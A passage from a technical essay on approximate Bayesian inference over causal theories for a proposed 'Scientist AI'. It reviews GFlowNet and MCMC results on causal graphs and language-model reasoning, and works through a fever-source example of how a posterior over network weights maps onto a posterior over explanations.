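DAG-GFlowNet requires the likelihood of a graph averaged over all possible values of its parameters, which describe how each variable depends on its causes. A formula for this average exists only for a few simple kinds of model. Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters*, avoided the average with JSP-GFN, a method that first builds a graph and then samples its parameters. Small neural networks can represent the dependencies, so a posterior over their weights can form one part of a posterior over explanations.

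They compared the method with the exact posterior, again using five variables and 20 datasets of 100 observations. The error in the table is the root-mean-square difference between estimated and exact arrow probabilities.

| Method | Error in arrow probabilities | Correlation with exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| JSP-GFN | 0.018 | 0.998 |
| BCD Nets (variational) | 0.215 | 0.819 |
| VBG (GFlowNet for graphs, variational for parameters) | 0.237 | 0.816 |
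| DiBS (variational) | 0.312 | 0.737 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.357 | 0.067 |

JSP-GFN is clearly accurate at this size, but its lead over the Markov chain is harder to interpret because the baseline was probably weak. With only 29,281 graphs to visit, a well-tuned chain should come close to the exact answer.

JSP-GFN also predicted new data better than any of its rivals on linear models with 20 variables, and about as well on non-linear ones. The largest test used 2,628 measurements of the activity of 61 genes. JSP-GFN's loss on held-out data (negative log-likelihood) was about 265,000, compared with 1.07 million for the better of two Markov chain methods. On the 11 proteins, however, that Markov chain method did slightly better.

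Beyond five variables, Deleu and colleagues could no longer compare JSP-GFN with the exact posterior. They checked whether the logarithm of the probability of building each sampled theory rose at the same rate as the logarithm of its reward, as it should, and found that it did on simulated data with 20 variables. They concluded that the approximation was accurate "at least around the modes it captures". Because the test used only theories the sampler had produced, it could not show whether the sampler had missed other modes.

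JSP-GFN did worse on the same check with the full protein dataset of 4,200 measurements, where it underestimated the probabilities of the theories it sampled. The match was much better with a random 100 of those measurements. DAG-GFlowNet had a similar problem with larger datasets, which Deleu and colleagues attribute to the shape of the posterior. Suppose an extra arrow raises the log-likelihood by 0.1 per observation. With 100 observations, it makes the theory about 22,000 times as probable, and with 1,000 observations, more than $10^{43}$ times. The network has to reproduce these jumps exactly. Scaling the scores down would make training easier, but the network would then learn a flattened version of the posterior. Scientist AI would learn from far more data than any of these samplers, so this difficulty matters for it.

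### Larger graphs in 2025 and 2026

The test with 61 genes still appears to be the largest use of a GFlowNet to infer a causal graph. Recent GFlowNet research mostly uses structure learning as a small benchmark for new training methods. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) uses five variables again, and *gfnx* (2025), a software library for fast GFlowNet training, includes a benchmark with exact posteriors available. Researchers can measure accuracy on these benchmarks, but the results show little about how well GFlowNets infer larger graphs.

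*Amortized Bayesian Causal Discovery of Extended Factor Graphs* (Gu, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a variational method that scales much further, to thousands of variables, and can use interventions even when nobody knows which variables they affected. On simulated data, it was well calibrated and more accurate than earlier approximate Bayesian methods. The paper also proves that the most probable graph under the method's posterior is either the true one or one that the data cannot distinguish from it. This is the strongest evidence so far that inference over causal theories can scale. It does not establish how close the whole distribution is to the exact posterior, which nobody can compute at that size. *Generalizing Metropolis-Hastings for DAG Sampling* (Nikzad and Koivisto, 2026) reports that exact algorithms for finding even the single most probable graph usually reach only about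 30 variables, or about 100 in favourable cases.

Markov chain methods have also improved. Nikzad and Koivisto report that a sampler called Gibby outperformed DAG-GFlowNet, DiBS and an established Markov chain method. The early comparisons that favoured GFlowNets therefore no longer reflect the best Markov chain methods.

GFlowNets have recently done very well at sampling random tables of zeros and ones with fixed row and column totals, which ecologists and others use, for example, to test whether species share sites more often than chance would predict. Chen and colleagues trained one GFlowNet on 1,904 sets of totals and tested it on 1,190 new ones, for tables of up to 870 rows. Without further training, it matched or beat the best of 31 hand-designed methods on all but three of the new sets. This is fully amortized inference, whereas DAG-GFlowNet and JSP-GFN have to be trained again for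 every new dataset. But the table problem has two advantages that a search for scientific theories lacks. Every valid table has the same reward, so the target has no peaks separated by improbable regions, and a quick test identifies which steps can still lead to a valid table.

### Theories that the network never builds

A GFlowNet can have zero loss on everything it samples and still miss half of the posterior. Suppose the officer's network never samples an explanation that includes the market. It samples "well only" with probability 0.8 and "neither" with probability 0.2, and its estimated total is 5. The loss on "well only" is (ln(5 × 0.8 / 4))² = 0, and the loss on "neither" is (ln(5 × 0.2 / 1))² = 0, so on-policy training stops changing the network. The network assigns zero probability to the market being a source, while the true probability is 0.5. The estimated total is half of what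 it should be, but nobody would notice, because the true total is unknown.

In practice, a network rarely gives any step a probability of exactly zero. If it names the market once in a million runs, that run will eventually produce a very large loss, and training will start to correct the network. But a million samples may exceed the training budget, and a theory that takes many improbable steps may never be sampled.

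The usual remedy is to train with a policy that explores more than the one the network will use afterwards. DAG-GFlowNet takes some steps at random during training and stores past steps to learn from them again. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues tested a similar idea on a 128-by-128 grid with four separated high-reward regions, by making the sampler less likely to stop early. With trajectory balance, the sampler found all four regions with or without this change, but much faster with it.

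Random steps work when there are few theories. But with thirty possible sources, a uniformly random choice picks any particular theory only about once in a billion attempts, and 20 variables allow about $2 \times 10^{72}$ causal graphs. At that scale, the search has to rely on patterns. If several good theories share a feature, the network may give a higher probability to other theories with that feature before it has built them. This generalisation is the main reason to use a neural network, but it doesn't help the network find a good theory that resembles nothing it has seen.

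A more directed remedy is to train a second sampler to look for the first one's mistakes. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) uses the first sampler's loss to guide the second, and reports better results on simulated causal graphs. This guidance still depends on theories that one of the two has already sampled. If neither has sampled a theory close to the market explanation, there is no large loss to guide the second sampler towards it.

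The network can also learn from theories that people supply. The backward policy takes a finished theory apart step by step, and the forward policy trains on the reversed path as if the network had built the theory itself. This is a concrete way to carry out the 2025 proposal to provide Scientist AI with every theory that scientists have put forward. Known theories can also test the sampler. If it almost never builds a well-supported theory, it is missing a mode. The trajectory balance paper ran a similar test in drug design, with about $10^{16}$ possible molecules, by measuring how well a network's probabilities matched the rewards of molecules held out from training.

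In 2025, Bengio and colleagues drew a related distinction between missing a mode and getting its details wrong. They call doubt about a computed probability "computational uncertainty" when more computation, rather than more data, would remove it, and they suggest allowing for it by putting confidence intervals around the system's answers. Intervals can work for errors of detail, where the sampler has nearby theories to learn from. But an interval estimated only from theories that leave out the market would be narrow and centred on the wrong answer, so it would not warn the officer.

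### The alternative of walking from theory to theory

Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of methods that includes the HMC sampler used as a reference for posteriors over network weights, needs no training. A chain starts at one theory and repeatedly proposes a small change to it. In a simple version, the chain always moves to the proposed theory if its unnormalised weight is higher than the current theory's. If the weight is lower, the chain moves with a probability equal to the proposed theory's weight divided by the current theory's. Over a long enough run, the share of time the chain spends on each theory approaches that theory's posterior probability.

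The method's weakness is that it can be slow to move between modes. Suppose the town's records made it nearly certain that exactly one source was at work, so that "well only" and "market only" kept their weights of 4 and 3 but "neither" and "both" each had a weight of 0.004. A chain that changes one source at a time has to pass through one of these improbable theories to get from the well to the market. It would leave "well only" about once in 1,000 steps, and half the time it would go straight back. If the theories between modes are even less probable, or there are more variables, a chain can stay near its starting point throughout any practical run.

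A trained GFlowNet builds every theory from scratch, so it doesn't have to pass through low-probability theories to get from one likely theory to another. It would produce "market only" in about 43% of its runs, whatever it had produced before. During training, though, it has to find the market theory just as the chain does, so it makes the problem easier only if it explores well or generalises from what it has already found. Its accuracy is also limited by what its network can represent, as the results with 50 variables suggest, whereas a chain approaches the exact posterior if it runs for long enough.

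Running either method several times gives a partial check for missing modes. *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (2025) compares five independent chains with exact arrow probabilities and plots the best and worst estimate for each pair of variables. Where no exact answer exists, disagreement between runs would show that at least one had missed something. Agreement is weaker evidence that nothing was missed, since every run may have missed the same theory.

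### How far these theories are from Scientist AI's

Bengio and colleagues cautioned in 2025 that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in narrow domains, and that is still true of GFlowNets on causal graphs. In the gene experiment, a theory consists of yes-or-no choices about 3,660 possible arrows between 61 named genes, and the numbers that go with the chosen arrows.

DAG-GFlowNet also differs in assuming that the data record every variable in the graph. Deleu and colleagues left hidden variables to future work, but Scientist AI would have to propose the hidden statements itself. In the fever town, it would have to propose the well starting from case records that mention neither wells nor markets.

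The scores would also be less reliable, because Scientist AI would have to use its own estimates, whereas in the simplest experiments a formula gives each graph's likelihood exactly. If those estimates were wrong, even a GFlowNet trained to zero loss would sample from the wrong posterior.

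## How well does hypothesis sampling work with language models?

A language model can suggest a well or a market as the source of a fever even when the case records mention neither. But its suggestions mostly reflect what people tend to write after such records, so they aren't samples from a posterior. Since 2023, researchers have used GFlowNets and related methods to train language models to sample text in proportion to a chosen score. This training now works on models with billions of parameters, but the score is often a poor substitute for prior times likelihood.

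### Reasoning as a latent variable

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, started this line of work, with Bengio as one of the team. They take a question $X$ and its answer $Y$, and treat the reasoning that connects them, $Z$, as a latent variable. In one of their examples, $X$ is "The cat was hungry", $Y$ is "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", and a plausible $Z$ is "She ate a mouse". The target is the posterior over the reasoning:

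$$p_{\text{LM}}(Z \mid X, Y) = \frac{p_{\text{LM}}(XZY)}{\sum_{Z'} p_{\text{LM}}(XZ'Y)} \;\propto\; p_{\text{LM}}(Z \mid X)\; p_{\text{LM}}(Y \mid XZ).$$

Here $XZY$ means the three texts joined end to end. The prior is the probability that the language model assigns to $Z$ after $X$, and the likelihood is the probability that it assigns to $Y$ after $XZ$. Scoring a given $Z$ is easy, but sampling one from the posterior is hard because the model generates text from left to right and $Z$ has to fit $Y$, which comes later.

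Hu and colleagues therefore fine-tune a copy of the model, using LoRA and a loss closely related to trajectory balance, and use the original model to provide the scores. For reasoning tasks, the copy receives only $X$ as input, so it can also produce reasoning for new questions without being given their answers.

One of their experiments directly measured how close a model's outputs came to a target distribution. They asked GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The original model strongly favoured some numbers, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence of its distribution from a uniform one was 3.37. GFlowNet training reduced this to less than 0.0001. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that maximises reward, taught the model to give valid numbers but left the distribution skewed, because every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet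 training clearly succeeded here, but the task had only about a hundred possible outputs and a target that is easy to write down.

Hu and colleagues measured performance on the other tasks. They trained GPT-J to judge whether sentences from film reviews were objective or subjective. For each sentence, they sampled ten pieces of reasoning and took a majority vote on the answer. With 10 labelled examples, accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 64.3% for supervised fine-tuning. With 50 examples, supervised fine-tuning was slightly more accurate, at 89.7% to 87.7%. They also trained a smaller model on 900 short stories to fill in a missing sentence. GPT-4 rated its sentences 3.4 on average, compared with 2.7 after supervised fine-tuning.

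The largest gains came on addition and subtraction problems, which GPT-J had to solve with a calculator that handled only two numbers at a time. The training data were 50 worked solutions and 1,000 problems with answers only, and no training problem had more than four numbers.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty worked examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
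| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

PPO did badly because it found texts that scored well but weren't valid uses of the calculator. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the original model, whose scores did not reliably distinguish good reasoning from bad. The GFlowNet's target contained the same faulty scores, but it did better because it spreads its samples over many solutions instead of concentrating on the highest-scoring ones.

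### Longer reasoning and larger models

Later methods handle much longer reasoning, and most of them change the target to do so. LaCoT is the closest to the original. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning*, Sun, Hua and colleagues (2025) applied it to questions about images. They trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL on 3,000 examples, with reasoning of about 1,000 tokens. Scoring the reasoning after every token would have taken too long, so they scored it after every eighth token and interpolated the scores in between.

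When the model explored freely, it began to produce meaningless text. Sun and colleagues therefore discard any sampled reasoning that scores too far below a reference solution from a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, and tighten this threshold over the first 50 training steps. This prevents the meaningless text, but the sampler is not trained on how improbable the discarded reasoning should be.

On MathVista, a test of mathematical questions with pictures, the larger LaCoT model scored 68.4%, compared with 63.7% for the original model and 62.6% for a version trained with GRPO, another reward-maximising method. The gain depended on how LaCoT chose its final answer. Sun and colleagues rank the answers by an estimate of each one's probability, averaged over several samples of reasoning. When they instead picked the single answer with the highest score, accuracy fell to 62.2%. Ranking by the averaged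 estimate helped a model with only supervised fine-tuning less, raising its accuracy from 62.7% to 64.4%. The sampler and the averaging worked much better together than either did alone, which is some evidence that averaging over explanations is useful.

The largest models so far are those of Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, who trained language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. Their sampler writes a complete solution $y$ to a problem $x$, and the basic target is

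$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\beta\, r(x, y)\big).$$

The original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, acts as the prior, and the exponential takes the place of a likelihood. The reward $r$ depends on whether the final answer is right, and the constant $\beta$ controls how strongly correct answers count. The formula resembles Bayes' rule, but nothing in the data determines $\beta$, which Zhu and colleagues set to 15.

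Two practical changes move the target further from a posterior. FlowRL samples eight solutions to each problem and rescales their rewards using the group's average and spread. A correct solution therefore scores more than two and a half times as high when it is the only correct one of the eight as when four are correct. FlowRL also divides the log-probabilities by the number of tokens, $|y|$, because training on solutions of up to 8,000 tokens was otherwise unstable. With $\hat r$ for the rescaled reward and $Z$ for the learned total, a solution with zero loss then has probability

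$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{e^{\beta \hat r}}{Z}\right)^{|y|},$$

so the same reward changes the probability of a long solution far more than that of a short one. FlowRL beat GRPO by an average of 10.0% and PPO by 5.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, and its solutions were more varied. These results support it as a training method, but they don't show that it samples from a posterior.

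Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PowerFlow*, removed the reward for correct answers altogether. Their target is the original model's own distribution raised to a power,

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha},$$

with $\alpha = 4$ for most reasoning experiments. This is the same operation as cooling a posterior to a temperature of 1/4. It makes the model favour solutions that it already considers probable, and it uses no new evidence about which are right. If the health officer did this to her posterior, the well theory would rise from 0.4 to 0.72, and the probability that the market is a source would fall from 0.5 to 0.27.

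Sharpening nevertheless worked well for mathematics. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 18,000 questions without answers, and its average score on six benchmarks rose from 25.0% to 42.2%. GRPO, which used the answers, reached 42.4%. The model evidently had useful knowledge that did not show in its ordinary samples.

Ordinary trajectory balance failed on this task. Every extra token lowers the probability of a text, and raising probabilities to the fourth power magnifies the gap between short and long texts, so the model soon learned to give extremely short responses. Chen and colleagues corrected for length and then checked how far the correction had distorted the target. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 9% of pairs of responses were ranked in the wrong order compared with the ideal distribution. This is a rare measurement of closeness to a target over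 long texts, but it covers only the order of the probabilities, and a sampler can rank every response correctly while giving them badly wrong probabilities.

A comparison with Markov chain Monte Carlo also suggests that PowerFlow's sampling is inexact. A slower method that uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample from the same kind of sharpened distribution, without any training, scored 39.8% on the 7-billion-parameter model. If both methods sampled their targets exactly, they should score about the same, although PowerFlow's length correction and its penalty for badly formatted answers may explain part of the difference in scores.

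Some samplers don't produce text. *Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) samples reasoning as a series of vectors inside the model, with a score that rewards correct answers and penalises length. Its accuracy was 9.5% higher on average than that of strong methods of the same kind, and its reasoning was 27.2% shorter. But nobody can read the vectors as claims about the world, so this approach fails Scientist AI's first requirement.

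### Prompts scored by counting correct answers

Finding a good prompt is similar to finding a good explanation. Given some inputs and outputs, which instruction would account for them? Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GFLOWPO*, train one language model to write such instructions for another, using samplers with 2 to 11 billion parameters. They begin with an ordinary posterior over prompts $z$,

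$$p(z \mid D, M) \;\propto\; p(D \mid z)\; p_{\text{ref}}(z \mid M),$$

where $D$ is a small set of examples and $M$ is the text that asks the sampler for an instruction. The likelihood $p(D \mid z)$ is the probability that the second model gives the right outputs when it follows the prompt.

However, Cho and colleagues found that this likelihood was a poor guide to how well a prompt would work. They sampled 1,000 prompts for each of six text-classification tasks and compared each prompt's likelihood, its accuracy on the training examples and its accuracy on new ones. On all six tasks, the likelihood correlated less strongly with accuracy on new examples than training accuracy did. They therefore replaced the likelihood with the number of training examples the model classifies correctly using the prompt, plus a small constant.

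Likelihood and accuracy can rank prompts differently because one confident mistake can outweigh many correct answers. Suppose that with one prompt, a model answers 19 of 20 yes-or-no questions correctly, giving each of those answers a probability of 0.9, but gives the correct answer to the last question a probability of only 0.00001. With a second prompt, it answers 15 correctly, with a probability of 0.6 each, and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on each of the other five. The second prompt has the higher likelihood, by a factor of about 3.6.

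Counting correct answers fixes this problem, but the result is no longer a posterior, because it doesn't become more certain as evidence accumulates. Suppose one prompt gets 20 of 20 questions right and another gets 10 right, and the model always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.8. The better prompt's likelihood is about a million times higher, but its count is only twice as high. With 200 questions and the same success rates, the likelihood ratio would be about 10^60, while the ratio of counts would still be two.

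GFlowPO still found good prompts. With a 7-billion-parameter model in both roles, it averaged 78.7% on the six classification tasks, compared with 76.0% for the best rival method. But most of the improvement came from a heuristic that puts good earlier prompts into $M$ as examples. On ten text-generation tasks, the heuristic raised accuracy from 75.2% to 80.2%. Switching from on-policy to off-policy training added 0.8 points without the heuristic and 2.2 points with it.

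The heuristic also changes the prior throughout training, so the sampler has no fixed target to match. Cho and colleagues use it because a GFlowNet can focus on only a fairly narrow region of possible prompts at a time. This is acceptable for finding one good prompt, but Scientist AI needs to find every explanation that has substantial probability.

### Theories about an environment

*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what Scientist AI needs, because its method searches for plain-language theories of how a world works. The method was tested in a text-based game in which water makes seeds grow, grown plants feed small animals, and larger animals need two plants. One copy of Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, proposes a set of rules. A second copy, given these rules, predicts the outcome of each action. The rules score well if the second copy assigns high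 probability to the observed outcomes.

The search is a simple form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. Levy and colleagues intend a uniform prior over rules, so whether the chain moves to a new set depends only on the likelihoods. But this gives the right posterior only if the model is equally likely to propose a change and its reverse, which is not true of a language model. If it tends to propose familiar-sounding rules, that tendency acts as a hidden prior. The target distribution also changes during the search because each round uses only the most recent observations.

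The rules improved prediction. Without them, the real outcome of watering a seed was never among the model's three most probable outcomes, but it was among them 94% of the time with rules based on data that resembled the test. When a separate program had to learn which actions to try, the best version reached 74%.

Levy and colleagues then changed the wording of the game while keeping its laws the same. For example, instead of saying that the objects "transform into" a potato, a message now said that the potato "results from combining the objects". Accuracy on every kind of growth fell to zero, although a true rule that water makes seeds grow should have been just as useful after the rewording. The theories often contained copied examples of the game's messages. In the original game, they had also raised the probability of wrong outcomes as well as right ones. Part of their high score therefore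 came from showing the model how the game's messages are worded.

Levy and colleagues say they aim to find theories that improve the model's predictions "instead of producing correct theories". They also found that the search could get stuck. The share of proposed rules it accepted fell from about 20% to about 2%, and different runs settled on different groups of similar theories. This is the familiar problem of a single chain staying near one mode.

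Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, avoids using a language model to score theories. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna proposes each theory as a set of equations that a computer can run, and ordinary statistical software fits the equations to the data and computes their likelihood. In the chemistry experiments, a theory's weight is proportional to

$$\hat L \, n^{-k/2},$$

where $\hat L$ is its likelihood after fitting, $k$ is the number of fitted parameters and $n$ is the number of observations. Each extra parameter must therefore improve the fit enough to justify itself. If even the best theory predicts poorly, the system asks the language model for new ones. It also chooses the next experiment by looking for one on which the leading theories disagree.

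The chemistry benchmark contains 57 simulated enzyme reactions, each with a hidden law that determines its speed. With up to 25 experiments per reaction, the system predicted speeds under new conditions much more accurately than an earlier method that combined a language model with automated equation search. In one example, it found the exact law after 15 experiments. In another, it chose a law in which the speed levels off at high concentrations, although under the true law it keeps rising.

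How well an explicit likelihood works still depends on its assumptions. With the same candidate theories and data, the average prediction error on one simulated neuron was 0.38 when the likelihood allowed for random fluctuations inside the cell and 7.41 when it did not.

The posterior in this system covers only a short list of theories, at most 24 at a time in the chemistry tests. A theory that the language model never proposes gets no probability. The system also bases its chemistry predictions on the highest-weighted theory alone. Because Murphy evaluates the system by its predictions, not by whether it recovers the true mechanism, the results don't show whether the theories' weights are calibrated.

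### When the scores themselves are wrong

These methods differ more in how they score their samples than in how they learn or search.

| What the method produces | Largest model | What determines the score | What the main results measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning (Hu and colleagues) | 6 billion parameters | Language model's likelihood | Accuracy; closeness for random numbers |
| Reasoning about images (Sun and colleagues) | 7 billion | Language model's likelihood | Accuracy and diversity |
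| Mathematical solutions (Zhu and colleagues) | 32 billion | Correctness of the answer | Accuracy and diversity |
| Mathematical solutions (Chen and colleagues) | 7 billion | Original model's probability | Accuracy and diversity; ranking of responses |
| Vectors inside the model (Zou and colleagues) | Not compared here | Correctness, likelihood and length | Accuracy and length |
| Prompts (Cho and colleagues) | 11 billion | Number of correct answers | Accuracy |
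| Theories in words (Levy and colleagues) | 3.8 billion | Language model's likelihood | Accuracy of predictions |
| Theories in equations (Murphy) | GPT-5.6 Luna | Computed likelihood | Accuracy of predictions |

When a theory is written in words, a model has to estimate how probable the data would be if the theory were true. Any bias in those estimates also biases the target distribution.

Small biases can have large effects because likelihoods multiply. Suppose a language model scores the health officer's theories on 50 case records and overestimates the probability of each record by 10% under theories that include the market. After 50 records, both market theories have about 117 times too much weight. A GFlowNet with zero loss on every theory would assign a probability of 0.99 to the market being a source, when the correct posterior probability is 0.5. Further training would not correct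 this error, and if the bias continued, each new record would make the error worse.

The prior has a related weakness. Hu and colleagues use the probability that a language model would write the explanation, which favours familiar explanations, including popular mistakes, over unfamiliar ones that may be true. They acknowledge that their method improves a model's inference but not its knowledge, so it does not solve problems such as poor calibration.

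Counting correct answers limits the damage from biased likelihoods, but it doesn't produce a posterior. Writing theories as equations makes the likelihood much more trustworthy, but only for theories that a computer can simulate. It is hard to see how to write equations for a claim about a witness's motives or the meaning of a historical document. Scientist AI is supposed to handle such claims too, so it would need to learn to score them well, and none of these experiments tests whether a model can.

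### Sampling a sentence and judging a claim

How often a model writes a sentence is also different from the probability that the sentence is true. In the officer's posterior, "the well is a source" has a probability of 0.6 and "the market is a source" 0.5. Both can be true, so these probabilities can add up to 1.1. But a sampler that writes one sentence per run can't write the first in 60% of its runs and the second in 50%.

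The officer's GFlowNet avoided this problem because each of its theories answered both questions. She could find the probability of a claim by counting the samples in which it was true. Counting is much harder with free text, because many different sentences can express the same claim, and most explanations leave other questions unanswered. If the only claim in a sample is that the well is contaminated, someone still has to decide whether it implies anything about the market.

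A sentence can also score well without being true, because Hu and colleagues' target rewards reasoning that makes the answer probable. For instance, if a resident has blamed the market, both "the market is making people ill" and "people are repeating a rumour about the market" make that remark more probable. Scientist AI would have to judge how likely each statement is to be true, but a language model's prior depends heavily on how likely people are to write it.

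Hu and colleagues note that their method could sample sets of statements instead of single strings if a model can supply the likelihood, but they leave this for later work. The 2026 Scientist AI design avoids the problem by having the Predictor assign a probability to each statement directly. A trained sampler could still serve as the Explainer in that design, but the frequencies of its samples could not replace the Predictor's probabilities.

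## When does a posterior over weights contain a posterior over explanations?

The health officer could also try to get her theories from a posterior over weights, if she has a rule that assigns a theory to each setting of the weights. Suppose she trains a small network to score how ill each resident is. It adds $w_1$ to the score of a resident who drinks from the well and $w_2$ to the score of one who eats at the market. She decides that a place counts as a source of the fever if its weight is above 0.385. Every setting then corresponds to exactly one of her four theories. For example, $(w_1, w_2) = (1.5, 0.1)$ means "well only".

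To find the probability of "well only", she adds up the posterior probability of every setting that expresses it. With $g(w)$ for the theory that $w$ expresses, the result for any theory $h$ is

$$p_g(h \mid D) = \int_{g(w)=h} p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

This is the induced posterior. Its probabilities always add up to 1, so it looks like a posterior over theories even when it is the wrong one. It matches the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the theories themselves if three conditions hold:

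- At least one setting of the weights expresses each theory that has a prior above zero.
- The settings that express a theory have a total prior probability equal to that theory's prior.
- Each of those settings makes the data exactly as probable as the theory does.

The proof takes one line:

$$\int_{g(w)=h} p(w \mid D)\,dw = \frac{1}{Z}\int_{g(w)=h} p(w)\,p(D \mid w)\,dw = \frac{p(D \mid h)}{Z}\int_{g(w)=h} p(w)\,dw = \frac{p(h)\,p(D \mid h)}{Z}.$$

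Weight settings that express the same theory may still assign different strengths to a source. It is then enough that their likelihoods, averaged over the prior, equal the theory's likelihood.

The officer chose 0.385 because her prior gave the market a probability of 0.35 of being a source, and a standard bell curve has 35% of its probability above 0.385. But the usual prior treats the weights as independent, so it gives "neither", "well only", "market only" and "both" probabilities of about 0.42, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.12, while hers are 0.40, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10. If everything else matched, the induced posterior would give the market a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. That error is small, but Scientist AI's prior halves with every extra bit in a theory, and a bell curve over weights doesn't guarantee anything similar.

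A worse problem arises when no setting of the weights expresses a theory. Suppose the officer considers the theory that market food harms only people who also drink from the well. Her network can only add two separate effects, so this theory has probability zero, and no evidence can raise it.

### When the records cannot separate two weights

Even if all three conditions hold, an approximate weight posterior can make the induced posterior over explanations badly wrong. Suppose 50 residents in the records both drank from the well and ate at the market, and everyone else did neither. The 50 have an average score of 2, and each score includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. These records closely constrain the sum of the two weights but not how it is divided between them.

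In Bayesian calculations with bell curves it is convenient to work with precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Each weight has a prior precision of 1, and the 50 records add a precision of 50 on the sum. The exact posterior is a Gaussian with precision matrix and covariance matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 51 & 50 \\ 50 & 51 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{101}\begin{pmatrix} 51 & -50 \\ -50 & 51 \end{pmatrix}.$$

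Each weight has a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{51/101} = 0.71$, and the two are almost perfectly negatively correlated, so if the market's weight is high, the well's must be low.

IVON learns a diagonal Gaussian, which cannot represent that correlation. The diagonal Gaussian that minimizes the usual Kullback-Leibler divergence has the right means, but its precisions are the diagonal entries of the posterior's precision matrix. Its standard deviation for each weight is therefore $1/\sqrt{51} = 0.14$, which is five times too small.

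| Theory | Exact posterior | Best diagonal Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Well only | 0.20 | less than 0.00001 |
| Market only | 0.20 | less than 0.00001 |
| Both | 0.61 | more than 0.9999 |

The diagonal Gaussian gives almost no probability to two theories that should together have 40%. An officer who relied on it would be certain that closing the market would help.

More data of the same kind makes this worse. With 5,000 such residents, the diagonal Gaussian's standard deviation falls to 0.014, while the true one stays at 0.71. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal the error either. For residents who use both places, only the sum matters, and the diagonal Gaussian is slightly too cautious about it, with a standard deviation of 0.20 instead of 0.14. The error appears only when someone uses one place without the other, or when the officer asks what would happen if she closed one of them.

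A deep ensemble would do much better in this example. Gradient descent on these records always moves both weights by the same amount, so it never changes the difference between them. If the officer draws the starting weights from the prior and trains many networks, their market weights will have a standard deviation of 0.71, which is the correct value. The error therefore comes from the diagonal family, not from using a distribution over weights.

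### Many settings, one function

A weight posterior can also have many modes that all represent the same hypothesis. In a network with a hidden layer, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the list of weights but not the network's output. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so each well-fitting setting of the weights has that many equivalent versions.

An approximation that covers only one of the 3,628,800 copies misses nearly all of the weight posterior, but its predictions are all correct. Its divergence from the full posterior is ln 3,628,800, or about 15.1. The diagonal Gaussian in the fever example has a divergence of only 1.6, but it discards two theories that are still plausible. The divergence that variational methods minimise over weights is therefore a poor guide to how well they preserve hypotheses. Counting modes is no better, because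 a method can find thousands of modes that all represent the same theory.

Scientist AI would also face redundancy. Bengio and colleagues point out that many different programs can implement the same causal model, so several can be true at once, and that recognising equivalent programs can be subtle enough that the system would have to learn to do it. Some distinct models are also impossible to tell apart, such as one in which a body's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds and one in which its mass in pounds determines its mass in kilograms.

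Copies cancel out only if every hypothesis has the same number of them. If a function needs only three of the ten hidden units, the weights of the other seven can vary widely, so far more weight settings express it and it has a higher prior probability than functions that need more units.

### What newspapers print and what caused the fever

In the examples so far, the network's weights represent theories about the fever. Now suppose the officer trains a network on the town's newspapers to predict what they will print next, and computes the weight posterior exactly. If 90 of 100 articles attribute the fever to the market, the network will give a probability of about 0.9 that the next article does too. This is a correct prediction about newspapers, but no setting of the weights represents a cause of the fever, so the officer has no rule $g$ to apply and no probabilities to add up.

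She can fix this by changing the model. She adds a latent variable $t$ for whether the market is a source, and lets it influence what the newspapers print. Inference over the weights $w$ then gives a probability for the truth of the claim:

$$p(t \mid D) = \int p(t \mid D, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

The answer depends on how the newspapers behave. If they would blame the market in 90% of articles whether or not it was a source, the articles are no evidence, and the probability that it was a source stays at her prior of 0.35. If they would blame it in 90% of articles when it was a source and 85% when it was not, the 100 articles raise the probability to 0.62.

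The choice of model is therefore separate from the choice of inference method. A posterior over weights can cover what is true if the model has variables for it. A GFlowNet that samples theories of what newspapers print would provide no more information about the fever than the original network did. Scientist AI's design already includes such variables, because it separates what is true from what people assert. Bengio and colleagues argue that this loses nothing, since one can still predict the next word by asking for the probability that the text continues in any of the ways that begin with that word. A network that has learned only to predict words offers no comparable way to infer what is true from what people write.

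Adding a latent variable does not guarantee that it has the intended meaning. If a model in which $t = 1$ stands for "the market is a source" fits the articles, a model in which $t = 1$ stands for the opposite fits them equally well. With a prior that treats the two alike, the exact posterior gives $t = 1$ a probability of 0.5 regardless of the articles. Swapping hidden units was harmless because nobody interprets them, but the officer needs $t$ to be named correctly. Choosing between the two models requires information besides the articles, such as laboratory tests of the market's food. Scientist AI's dataset would include such measurements. Its designers also expect language to help, since the words that name a latent fact also appear in people's claims about it.

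### Theories that contain a predictor

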